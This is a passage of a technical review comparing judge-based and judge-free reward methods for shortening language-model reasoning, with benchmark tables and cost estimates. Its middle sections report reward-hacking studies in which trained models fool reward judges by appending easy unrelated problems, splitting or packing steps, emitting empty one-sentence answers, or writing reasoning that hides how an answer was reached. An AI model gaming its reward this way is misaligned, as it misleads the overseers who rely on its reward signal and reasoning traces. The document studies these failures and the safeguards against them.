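Fine-tuning teaches the reasoner to copy traces that someone else has selected or edited. This can work well on problems like those in the training data and badly elsewhere. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* compares LC-R1 with fine-tuning and with DPO. After both kinds of training, more than 95% of the thinking came before the first correct answer, so the models had clearly learned to stop there. On MATH-500, fine-tuning shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output by 37% and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The results on the science questions of GPQA Diamond were very different:

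| Training | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 6,508 | 34.5% | 8,516 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.8% | 8,217 | 22.4% | 10,217 |
| DPO | 37.2% | 8,109 | 19.8% | 9,438 |
| LC-R1 | 47.2% | 4,604 | 33.6% | 4,489 |

Both baselines became less accurate, and their outputs got longer. The smaller model's scores of 22.4% and 19.8% are below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that many of its outputs ended without a usable answer.

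One likely reason is that the training examples never show the reasoner what to do when it gets stuck. Each trace ends at its first correct answer, so the examples leave out any later checks or recoveries. On an unfamiliar science question, the reasoner may fail to reach a clear answer and have no example to follow. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, also trains it on its own failed attempts. LC-R1 was trained only on mathematics too, but its reductions in length carried over to science.

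Later training may not repair the damage from fine-tuning. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* also reports results for O1-Pruner, another method for shortening traces. After training with O1-Pruner, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the fine-tuned version scored only 25.0%. This is a reason for caution about Yuan and colleagues' method, which also begins by fine-tuning on shortened traces and which they tested only on mathematics.

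But fine-tuning does not always generalize badly. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on its own shortest correct solutions to mathematics problems, its accuracy on programming problems rose slightly, from 31.3% to 33.4%. Training the model with DPO to prefer the shortest traces lowered its accuracy to 17.0%, while ChainPrune raised it to 35.0%. The choice of examples and the extra term in the loss may matter more than whether the method uses reinforcement learning. Science and programming are also different tests, so these results do not directly contradict LC-R1's.

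### Cost and precision

A single score is the simplest verdict to produce. The judge reads the trace once and writes one number, and nobody has to split the trace into steps. ConciseRL's judge cost less than $9 per training run, partly because the gate skips wrong answers. Wang and colleagues avoid these fees by using a small judge, but they first had to generate and score its training data with 72-billion-parameter models.

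The drawback is that a single score cannot identify which part of a trace was unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues replaced SCOPE-RL's step labels with a holistic score, traces became longer and less accurate, although the missing length factor may have contributed.

Editing gives a more precise training signal, since each example leaves out exactly the text that the judge considered unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues paid about $20 to prune their 3,335 traces, or 0.6 cents each, even though the judge had to process every piece separately. People can inspect the pruned traces before training and reuse them for other models. But if a necessary step is deleted, the model trains on an example that skips it, and the imitation stage doesn't check answers, so it can't correct the mistake.

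Preference pairs are less precise than edits because they compare whole traces, but they tolerate more error. A scoring mistake matters only if it reverses the order of two traces, and researchers can discard pairs with close scores, as Pan and colleagues do. But both pairs and edited traces are based on the reasoner's output before training. As training changes that output, the examples may cover waste the reasoner no longer produces and miss new kinds, unless someone samples fresh traces and runs the judge again.

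## What goes wrong when the reasoner learns to satisfy the judge?

During reinforcement learning, the judge labels new traces at every update, so its labels reflect the reasoner's current output. But the reasoner also gets thousands of chances to produce text that the judge labels wrongly, and if a wrong label leads to a high reward, training makes similar text more likely.

### Why an accurate judge can still mislead

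Suppose a judge labels 99.9% of ordinary traces correctly. All its mistakes come from one phrase, which appears in one trace in 1,000 and causes the judge to label repetition as progress. With 256 traces per update, training wrongly rewards the phrase about once every four updates at first, and each reward makes it a little more common. If the phrase spreads to 10% of traces, the same judge will mislabel 10% of them, so its accuracy on ordinary traces will no longer be a good estimate of its accuracy in training.

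Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how such patterns spread. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a language model that compared each answer with the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, had already found that judges of this kind can accept a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Lyu and colleagues mixed 14 such patterns into the model's fine-tuning data, then ran 300 updates against each of seven judges. Before training, they calculated each pattern's exposure:

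exposure = responses per update × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. The phrase in the example has an exposure of only 0.256, so it would probably need hundreds or thousands of updates to take over.

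A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on these answers but accepted a single opening brace on 63% of problems, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another judge was 93.3% accurate but accepted the brace on only 13% of problems, and the model exploited it in one run of three.

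The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in three control runs without them. These judges also graded final answers rather than steps. With a step judge, the worrying patterns may be common from the start, because reasoners already vary in when they state an answer and how they divide their work.

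### Weak points in the three rewards

DECS gives every thinking token the full reward until the correct answer first appears. A reasoner could therefore keep its unnecessary checks by doing them before it writes the answer. Suppose four correct rollouts are each 1,600 tokens long, and all four are checking their work at token 1,000. Two wrote the answer at token 800, and two have not written it yet. The first two get a reward of 0.99 at this position and the others get 1.1, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Training therefore discourages checking after the answer but encourages the same checking before it. Because DECS credits each token only with its own reward, the choice to delay the answer gets no higher reward, but the checking that follows does.

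Jiang and colleagues do not report delayed answers. Before training, about half of the thinking was necessary, and training then cut the 7-billion-parameter model's output by half, so the text before the answer cannot have grown much on average. Some traces may still delay the answer.

Another weak point is that DECS divides traces at words such as "Wait" and "But". If a check follows the answer without such a word, it stays in the answer's chunk and earns the full reward. Both words became much rarer during training, which could mean either that the reasoner checked less or that it only stopped introducing its checks with them. The traces also became shorter, which suggests that many checks did disappear.

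LC-R1 creates the opposite incentive, because its length reward counts only the text up to the first correct answer. If the longest rollout in a group has 4,000 tokens after shortening, a rollout that reasons for 2,000 tokens before reaching the answer gets a length reward of 0.50. One that guesses right at the start and keeps only 200 tokens gets 0.95. A ten-token guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore raises the length reward by about 0.0225 on average, while its extra length lowers the reward by about 0.0025. Habitual guessing would eventually lower accuracy, especially if the reasoner learned to stop after its guesses. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* does not report this behavior, so it is only a possibility.

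SCOPE-RL depends on how the judge divides the text into steps. The table uses the earlier 20-step trace, which has 12 useful steps, 4 mechanical ones and 4 wasted ones. The other versions all keep its full content.

| How the judge divides the same work | Steps | Useful share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 | 60% | 0.23 |
| Each mechanical step merged into a useful one | 16 | 75% | 0.29 |
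| The wasted steps merged as well | 12 | 100% | 0.44 |
| Each useful step split in two, the others unchanged | 32 | 75% | 0.26 |

The reasoner can increase its reward by packing more content into one step or by splitting content across several, depending on which steps are affected. The judge sets the step boundaries, but the reasoner can influence them, for example by putting an idea and its arithmetic in one sentence. Liu and colleagues report neither behavior. Their main results include token counts but not step counts, which would help detect both. The drop in tokens does show that the trained model was not simply regrouping the same text.

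SCOPE-RL's reward can also discourage a check that is worth making. Suppose the four wasted steps are a check, and the reasoner's first answer is right 80% of the time. Without the check, a correct trace earns 0.306, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.306 = 0.245. With the check, traces that were already right earn 0.226. If the check also corrects half of the wrong answers, and the judge labels it useful in those traces, the corrected traces earn about 0.314. The expected reward falls to 0.8 × 0.226 + 0.1 × 0.314 = 0.212, even though accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

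The check raises accuracy from 80% to 90% but lowers the reward. Even a check that caught every mistake would bring the expected reward to only 0.244. LC-R1 and DECS carry a similar risk that the reasoner will stop at a wrong first answer.

The evidence that reasoners drop valuable checks is indirect. Accuracy fell when DECS trained on more easy problems, which fits this explanation, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure which checks disappeared or what errors they would have caught. SCOPE-RL's average accuracy did not fall during the judged stage, so any such loss must have been offset by other gains.

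### When the judge is the only reward

Researchers have observed packing and splitting in training with a process reward model. *ScalePRM* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that placed its own step tags and received rewards from a generative judge, with no answer checker. The labels used to train the judge agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of steps. The model nevertheless learned three ways to exploit it:

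- **Adding another problem.** The model attempted the assigned problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge graded the appended solution and gave full marks. Rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.
- **Splitting steps.** One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps. If one step is wrong, this raises the correct share from 95% to 97%.
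- **Packing steps.** Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. The model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step tags.

Splitting and packing arose with the same kind of judge but different formulas, so the formula matters as much as the judge's accuracy. The first exploit disappeared once the reward required exactly one answer with nothing after it. With these format rules and a reward based on the judge's final verdict, the model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it trained on known answers. Exploitation can therefore be avoided even without an answer checker.

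In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results with two other process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the reward model's scores. With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a reward model that looks for the first wrong step has nothing to penalize.

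To find out why the Skywork scores had risen, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model's average was 0.246. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording usually changed scores by less than 0.1. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a reward model's scores can seem unaffected by style until training produces the styles that score highly.

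A judge that resisted one kind of attack could still be vulnerable to another. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but slightly lowered the Qwen model's. Yet reinforcement learning pushed the Qwen model's scores to their maximum faster than the Skywork model's.

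These experiments were unusually favorable to exploitation. The model being trained could solve almost none of the AIME problems, so it had few good solutions to learn from and lost nothing by giving an empty answer.

### What the safeguards prevent

The correctness gate is the strongest protection in LC-R1, DECS and SCOPE-RL. It gives no reward to an empty response or to a wrong answer followed by a different problem, regardless of how the judge labels the text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for programming, in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code.

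The gate works best when the answer checker is a fixed program. Lyu and colleagues used one to measure true accuracy, and it disagreed with a blind human check on only 5 of 200 responses. In all five, it had rejected a correct answer that was in the wrong format. Such errors only give the model an incentive to format its answers properly. A language model used as the checker can accept wrong answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept excessively long wrong answers, which would directly reward overthinking.

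The gate also changes where exploitation is likely. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted junk answer is often the only rewarded response in its group and so receives a large advantage. With a reliable gate, junk answers get no reward. But when every rollout is correct, differences in the judge's labels can determine the whole update, so a step judge is probably most likely to be exploited on easy problems.

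A gate cannot detect whether the reasoning led to the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for final answers encourage models to guess and verify, because a guessed answer receives the same reward as a derived one. It proposes penalizing poor methods during training, which again requires a judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correct answers reached through incorrect logic as a reported form of reward hacking, along with too few or overly short steps.

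Keeping the judge fixed makes rewards comparable throughout training and prevents the judge from drifting along with the reasoner, but it also leaves the judge's weaknesses open to exploitation for the whole run. This was true of the fixed judges in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, Tiwari and colleagues and *ScalePRM*. *ScalePRM* suggests updating the reward model alongside the reasoner in future work, which could fix weaknesses as they appear but could also introduce new ones.

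Evaluating with a different judge helps if that judge has different weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues found that one judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, while others accepted several of them on most problems. SCOPE-RL's gains also appeared under a second judge, which makes an exploit specific to the training judge unlikely, but the two judges could share a preference.

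The mathematicians' clear preference for SCOPE-RL's traces fills part of that gap, since experts would probably not have favored traces that only looked good to language models. But their preference also reflects the stage of training that didn't use a judge. Liu and colleagues could strengthen the evidence by having experts label steps in the trained model's traces and checking whether the judge's errors had increased.

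Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues turned it off in both stages, so nothing in the reward directly limited changes in style. *ScalePRM* kept a small penalty and still reported exploitation. Its results also show that smooth training doesn't prove a run is safe. With a judge that gave only a final verdict, training went smoothly for about 400 updates before suddenly collapsing.

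Testing for weak points before training may be the precaution that takes the least compute. To measure how often a model produced each pattern, Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what one training run uses. To test a step judge, researchers could present the same solution with its steps packed, split or reordered and see how much the reward changes.

### Measuring success with the training judge

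A judge's own labels are weak evidence that training against it has worked. LC-R1's extractor labels almost all of the thinking in LC-R1's traces as necessary, but the DECS detector finds more of it unnecessary.

| | LC-R1 extractor | DECS detector |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary share of LC-R1's thinking | 97% for the 7B model, 99% for the 1.5B model | About 90% |
| Test problems | Five mathematics benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
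| Traces counted | Not stated whether wrong ones are included | Correct ones only |
| End of the necessary part | End of the sentence with the answer | End of the chunk with the answer |

The different test sets could explain some of the gap. Wrong answers could also contribute, because the extractor keeps the whole trace when the trace never reaches the correct answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter LC-R1 model solved about 58% of the problems in the five benchmarks. If its correct traces were 90% necessary and all its wrong ones counted as 100% necessary, the average would be about 94%.

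False alarms by the DECS detector would also make LC-R1 look more wasteful. Ending at a chunk instead of a sentence has the opposite effect, because it counts more text as necessary. The gap is consistent with a reasoner that has adapted to its own judge but does not prove it. Running both judges on the same traces would be a much better test.

The comparison also favors DECS because DECS was trained on labels from its own detector. Jiang and colleagues' finding that more than 90% of DECS's thinking is necessary therefore has the same weakness as LC-R1's 97% figure. As described earlier, DECS also did better than LC-R1 on token counts and answer checks, which do not depend on either judge.

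A model can score well with the extractor and still perform poorly. In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a necessary share of 98.4%, almost the same as LC-R1's, but its accuracy was 12.8% lower relative to the original model's, the largest loss among the methods compared.

### Does the written reasoning remain a faithful record?

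People may read a model's reasoning to see how it reached an answer and whether it did anything it should not have. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a failure called implicit reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward and writes plausible but made-up reasoning that hides the exploit.

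Reinforcement learning can train a model to give answers that contradict its reasoning, even when the reward ignores the quality of that reasoning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems where the correct answer was always option A. They then shuffled the options in 135 test problems. According to a judge model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned its way to the correct answer but selected a wrong option, usually A, in 66% of its responses. Under a stricter numerical check, the rate was 19%. After training with shuffled options, the rates were 6% and zero, respectively.

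A careful reader could notice this mismatch, but the reasoning would not explain why the model chose A. By the judge's count, the effect was much weaker in larger Qwen models, at 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The experiment did not pressure the model to be brief, so it shows only that the written reasoning can become disconnected from the answer during training.

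Using a judge to label reasoning steps adds a reward for how the reasoning looks. SCOPE-RL lowers the reward when the reasoning contains needless doubts, reversals or errors. The reasoner can earn more by having fewer of them or by leaving them out of the text, and the judge cannot tell which happened because it reads only the text. For someone overseeing the model, an omitted doubt could be worse than a wordy trace, since it might have been the only sign that the model was unsure.

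DECS carries less of this risk because it gives the same reward to all text before the first correct answer, regardless of style. But it discourages the reasoner from reconsidering that answer. LC-R1's length reward also encourages the reasoner to leave out steps before the answer. If the reasoner can do those steps internally, its answer may stay correct while its trace shows less of how it got there, which makes the trace incomplete but not necessarily misleading.

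Shorter reasoning may also be easier to oversee, because an important step is less likely to go unnoticed among repetition. The mathematicians usually found SCOPE-RL's traces clearer and more coherent, and in the study by Min and colleagues, traces that stopped once the reasoning began to repeat itself justified their answers slightly better than full traces. But these studies measured how well the text reads or supports the answer, and a model could do well on both by writing a tidy argument for an answer it had reached in another way.

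The main experiments on LC-R1, DECS and SCOPE-RL do not show which effect is larger, because they measured accuracy, length and step labels but not faithfulness. Researchers could test this directly by planting a hint in some problems and counting how often the model uses the hint without mentioning it, before and after training for brevity. They would also need a comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement learning but no reward for brevity, because Mishra and colleagues' results show that training can separate reasoning from answers even without pressure on length.

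## Is a judge worth its cost, compared with methods that do without one?

A judge adds a second model to training, one that the reasoner can learn to exploit. It is worth adding only if the reasoner becomes more concise or more accurate than it would have without one. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to separate useful reasoning from waste without a judge in the training loop, using signals such as text length or the reasoner's own attention.

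### Where the other methods get their signal

ThinkPrune, LASER-D and TLMRE use total output length. ThinkPrune lowers the length limit in stages, and LASER-D adjusts its length reward to the difficulty of the problem. TLMRE compares the length of each correct rollout with the average for correct rollouts on the same problem and penalizes longer ones more. All three treat a trace as a whole, so training can discourage long correct answers. In an example from *DRPO*, a length penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

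*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces VSRM, which applies the truncation test during training. VSRM cuts each trace at words such as "however" and "wait", and at each cut it ends the thinking and has the reasoner write several answers. Each step's reward is the change in the share of correct answers. A step that raises the share from 25% to 100% gets a reward of 0.75, and a later check that leaves it at 100% gets none. A step that changes the share little gets a discounted part of the next large change, because it may have contributed to it. VSRM has the same weakness as the truncation test. On an easy problem, the reasoner may answer correctly at the first cut, in which case the steps that justify the answer get no reward.

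AttnPO uses the reasoner's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of these weights. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a few heads that concentrate on the essential steps while the model writes its final answer. To identify these heads, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label the steps of correct traces for 300 fairly easy problems, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The best head gave an essential step more attention than a redundant one in 95% of comparisons for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

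During training, AttnPO averages the scores of three such heads and uses the result to adjust a length penalty like TLMRE's. If a correct trace has a positive advantage, steps that receive little attention get less credit. If it has a negative advantage, steps that receive a lot of attention are exempt from the penalty. AttnPO uses judge models only once, to label steps before training starts. This labeling is hard, as the three models' limited agreement shows. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached only 0.59 for the smaller reasoner's traces and 0.64 for the larger one's. Nie and colleagues avoided hard problems because exploration that looks redundant there can still contribute to the solution.

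*ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are. The method sets aside the 20% of tokens it estimates to be most important, calculates the entropy of the rest and divides it by the maximum for a text of that length. For example, eight different tokens would give a reward of 1, while two tokens repeated four times each would give log 2 / log 8, or one third. In long texts, common words recur and entropy levels off while the maximum keeps growing, so the reward acts partly as a length penalty. The published formula does not check whether the answer is correct, which could become a problem in a run longer than the 200 updates Cai and colleagues used.

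*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRSP, which penalizes the number of segments in a trace instead of the number of tokens. A penalty on tokens can fragment the reasoning, so GRSP counts short and long segments separately and penalizes an excess of short ones more. Traces averaged 27 segments after training without any penalty, 52 with O1-Pruner, 142 with the length reward from L1, and 21 with GRSP. But GRSP saved few tokens: compared with the same reinforcement learning without a penalty, output was 1% shorter with one algorithm and 6% shorter with GRPO, and accuracy was 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points lower, respectively.

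The closest substitute for a judge is DASH, from *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It finds intermediate answers by searching for phrases such as "the answer is", then compares each one with the reference answer. The DECS detector works similarly but uses a language model instead of a pattern search. DASH then credits each segment according to the answer it leads to. Suppose a trace reaches the correct answer, 20, confirms it and then switches to 18. Ordinary GRPO would penalize the whole trace. DASH gives a little credit to the reasoning that first produced 20, rewards the confirmation and penalizes the segment that led to 18. Each further consecutive confirmation earns less.

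DASH makes use of harmful overthinking, which LC-R1, DECS and SCOPE-RL treat like any other wrong answer. But DASH improves accuracy more than length. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that removes a length bias. Adding DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5% and left the length unchanged. Phrases in which the model abandons an approach became 41% less common. The researchers used such phrases only to measure the results, not as a training signal.

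### The comparison by the developers of DECS

Jiang and colleagues compared DECS with several of these methods on the same two distilled models. The table gives averages over their seven benchmarks. They published only per-benchmark scores for LASER-D and VSRM, so the averages for those two methods are calculated from those scores.

| Method | Uses a judge | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
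|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | No | 45.8% | 3,975 | 62.2% | 4,940 |
| LASER-D | No | 46.4% | 4,359 | 61.7% | 4,722 |
| TLMRE | No | 46.8% | 5,498 | 61.2% | 5,142 |
| VSRM | No | 46.2% | 5,097 | 58.7% | 5,462 |
| LC-R1 | Yes | 42.9% | 5,202 | 60.3% | 4,823 |
| DECS | Yes | 47.8% | 4,000 | 62.5% | 3,968 |

ThinkPrune is the most informative comparison for DECS. With the smaller model, ThinkPrune used almost the same number of tokens as DECS and was 2 percentage points less accurate. With the larger model, accuracy was nearly the same, but DECS used 20% fewer tokens. Part of the 2-point margin comes from the 2024 AIME, which Jiang and colleagues also used to choose a setting for DECS. Without that benchmark, the margin is 1.6 points.

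LC-R1 uses a judge, but it was less accurate than the judge-free ThinkPrune with both models, and it used 31% more tokens with the smaller one. Having a judge is therefore not enough, and how a method turns the judge's marks into rewards evidently matters as much as having them.

The VSRM figures for the larger model are doubtful. Four of the average token counts are identical to those in VSRM's own paper, but three of the corresponding accuracies differ. On the 2024 AIME, for example, both papers report 6,773 tokens, but one reports an accuracy of 52.2% and the other 47.7%. Separate test runs are very unlikely to produce identical averages, so the row may combine results from different runs.

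### Comparisons by the developers of rival methods

Judge-free methods usually did better in tests run by their own developers. Yue and colleagues compared VSRM with LC-R1 on six mathematics benchmarks. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one version of VSRM averaged 46.2% accuracy and 4,502 tokens, against 44.2% and 4,674 for LC-R1. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 0.8 points higher at about the same length.

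Cai and colleagues retrained LC-R1 on two Qwen3 models and compared it with ENTRA on three English and three Chinese sets of math problems. The table shows average changes from the original models, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and language | LC-R1 length | LC-R1 accuracy | ENTRA length | ENTRA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, English | −46% | −0.1 | −38% | +0.5 |
| 8B, Chinese | −28% | +0.1 | −54% | +0.4 |
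| 4B, English | −53% | −0.8 | −40% | −0.5 |
| 4B, Chinese | −52% | −0.3 | −50% | +0.2 |

LC-R1 shortened the English solutions more, and ENTRA was slightly more accurate in all four cases. The paper gives LC-R1's first accuracy change as −0.93, but the individual benchmark scores give an average change of −0.09, so the published figure is apparently off by a factor of ten. Using −0.09, every gap in accuracy is below 0.6 points. Most of these problems are at school level, and the original models already scored about 94% or more on five of the six sets, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods compare on hard problems.

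The most useful later comparison is by Nie and colleagues, because it includes DECS. They retrained only TLMRE. They copied the published results for DECS, and for the other methods they either tested released models or copied published results. The table averages the five mathematics benchmarks that have scores for every method, and adds Jiang and colleagues' results for TLMRE on the same five.

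| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECS | 54.2% | 3,743 | 68.0% | 3,715 |
| LASER-D | 54.2% | 4,446 | 69.0% | 3,998 |
| AttnPO | 56.8% | 3,658 | 69.3% | 3,418 |
| TLMRE, retrained by Nie and colleagues | 57.1% | 4,735 | 70.2% | 4,977 |
| TLMRE, in Jiang and colleagues' test | 53.5% | 5,171 | 66.4% | 4,862 |

AttnPO did better than DECS on both measures with both models. Even TLMRE, a plain length penalty, was more accurate than DECS, although its traces were 27% and 34% longer with the two models. LASER-D, which did worse than DECS in the earlier comparison, matched DECS's accuracy with the smaller model and was a point more accurate with the larger one, but its traces were also longer.

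The last two rows are a reason not to read too much into this comparison. The same method scored 3.6 and 3.8 points higher in Nie and colleagues' paper than in the other, which is more than the gap between DECS and AttnPO. The difference probably comes from the amount of training, not from the starting models, which scored slightly lower in Nie and colleagues' tests. Nie and colleagues trained for 1,200 updates, while the published records for DECS cover about 180 to 250. Reinforcement learning raises accuracy by itself, so DECS might also have gained several points from a run of that length.

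AttnPO and TLMRE are easier to compare because Nie and colleagues trained both in the same way, starting from the same length-based reward. Over six benchmarks, the attention signal shortened the smaller model's output by 23% and the larger model's by 31%, and lowered their accuracy by 0.4 and 0.6 points. These changes are a fair estimate of the benefit of knowing which steps matter, beyond knowing the length. The token-level reward in DECS had a similar effect, shortening the smaller model's output by 22%.

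So information about individual steps seems to reduce token use by roughly a quarter, whether it comes from a judge or from attention. Nobody has yet compared the two sources using the same reasoner, data and number of updates. Outside mathematics, the published results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are also close. AttnPO scored 36.4% on GPQA with 3,358 tokens, and DECS 35.9% with 3,255. On programming problems, AttnPO was 2.7 points more accurate but used 26% more tokens.

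Neither Song and colleagues nor DASH tested a judge-based method. Comparing DASH with DECS would be especially useful because it would show how much a language model adds to a simple search for stated answers.

### What judging costs

Methods without a judge are not always cheaper. The table lists the work that each one adds to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Method | Extra work during training |
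|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, LASER-D, TLMRE | Counting tokens |
| GRSP, DASH | Searching the text for fixed words or patterns |
| AttnPO | Averaging attention weights during a pass over the text that training needs anyway |
| ENTRA | Scoring every token of each output with a 4-billion-parameter model |
| VSRM | Writing several extra answers at every cut, with the reasoner itself |
| LC-R1 | Copying each trace up to the first correct answer, with a 3-billion-parameter model |
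| DECS | A short verdict on each chunk of each correct rollout, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| SCOPE-RL | A list of step labels for each correct rollout, from a commercial model |

VSRM probably adds more work than DECS. If it cuts a trace in 20 places and samples 4 answers at each, the reasoner writes 80 extra answers for one rollout. ENTRA, like DECS, needs a second model to read the text. Cai and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to estimate the importance of tokens, even when training the 8-billion-parameter reasoner.

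The DECS detector has to give many verdicts. Song and colleagues, who also cut traces at keywords, counted 95 to 217 segments per trace on average in four open reasoning models. Based on its training settings, DECS appears to use 128 problems per update, with 16 rollouts each. If half of these 2,048 rollouts are correct and have 100 chunks each, an update requires about 100,000 verdicts. Even so, judging took less than 4% of the training time on average.

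A rough calculation shows when judging would save more computation than it uses. Over 250 updates, the 4% of computation spent on judging is equivalent to generating and training on about 20,000 rollouts. If generating a rollout and training on it takes three times as much computation as generating it alone, judging uses as much as 60,000 ordinary answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DECS's answers were a fifth shorter than ThinkPrune's, so the savings would offset the judging after about 300,000 answers. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a model trained for one research project might never reach it. With the smaller model, DECS's answers were no shorter than ThinkPrune's, and judging improved accuracy instead.

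DECS and AttnPO also require work before the reasoner is trained. Researchers train the DECS detector once and can then reuse it with other reasoners. AttnPO needs labels for only 300 traces, but researchers have to find the right attention heads again for each new reasoner.

SCOPE-RL avoids this preparation but pays for each call to a commercial judge. One pass through its 2,400 training problems, with 8 rollouts each, takes up to 19,200 calls, and the cost rises with the amount of training data. A laboratory that wanted to use role labels in a much longer run would have good reason to train its own small judge, as LC-R1 and DECS did.

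### The size of the models tested

Most of the evidence comes from small reasoning models. DECS was tested on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and its paper cites limited resources as the reason for not testing larger ones. The SCOPE-RL experiments used reasoning models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest trained on a judge's efficiency score in the studies covered here.

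Researchers have tested some of the methods without a judge on somewhat larger models. Song and colleagues trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that GRSP reduced token use at all three sizes, with little effect on accuracy. DASH raised average accuracy by 4.1 points over ordinary GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, compared with 0.5 points on the 4-billion-parameter model.

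Nearly all of these methods used mathematics problems with known answers for training. The tests on science and programming show that shorter reasoning can carry over to other subjects, but they don't show how a judge would perform during training on problems whose answers can't be checked by a fixed program.

The compute a judge uses should matter less for larger reasoners. A 1.5-billion-parameter detector uses the same compute per chunk whether the reasoner has 7 billion parameters or 70 billion, while the rest of training requires more. The detector's task also stays fairly easy, whereas a judge that labels roles has to follow the reasoning. If the reasoner becomes much more capable than that judge, the judge may label an unfamiliar but necessary step as useless, and replacing it with a stronger judge would require more compute.
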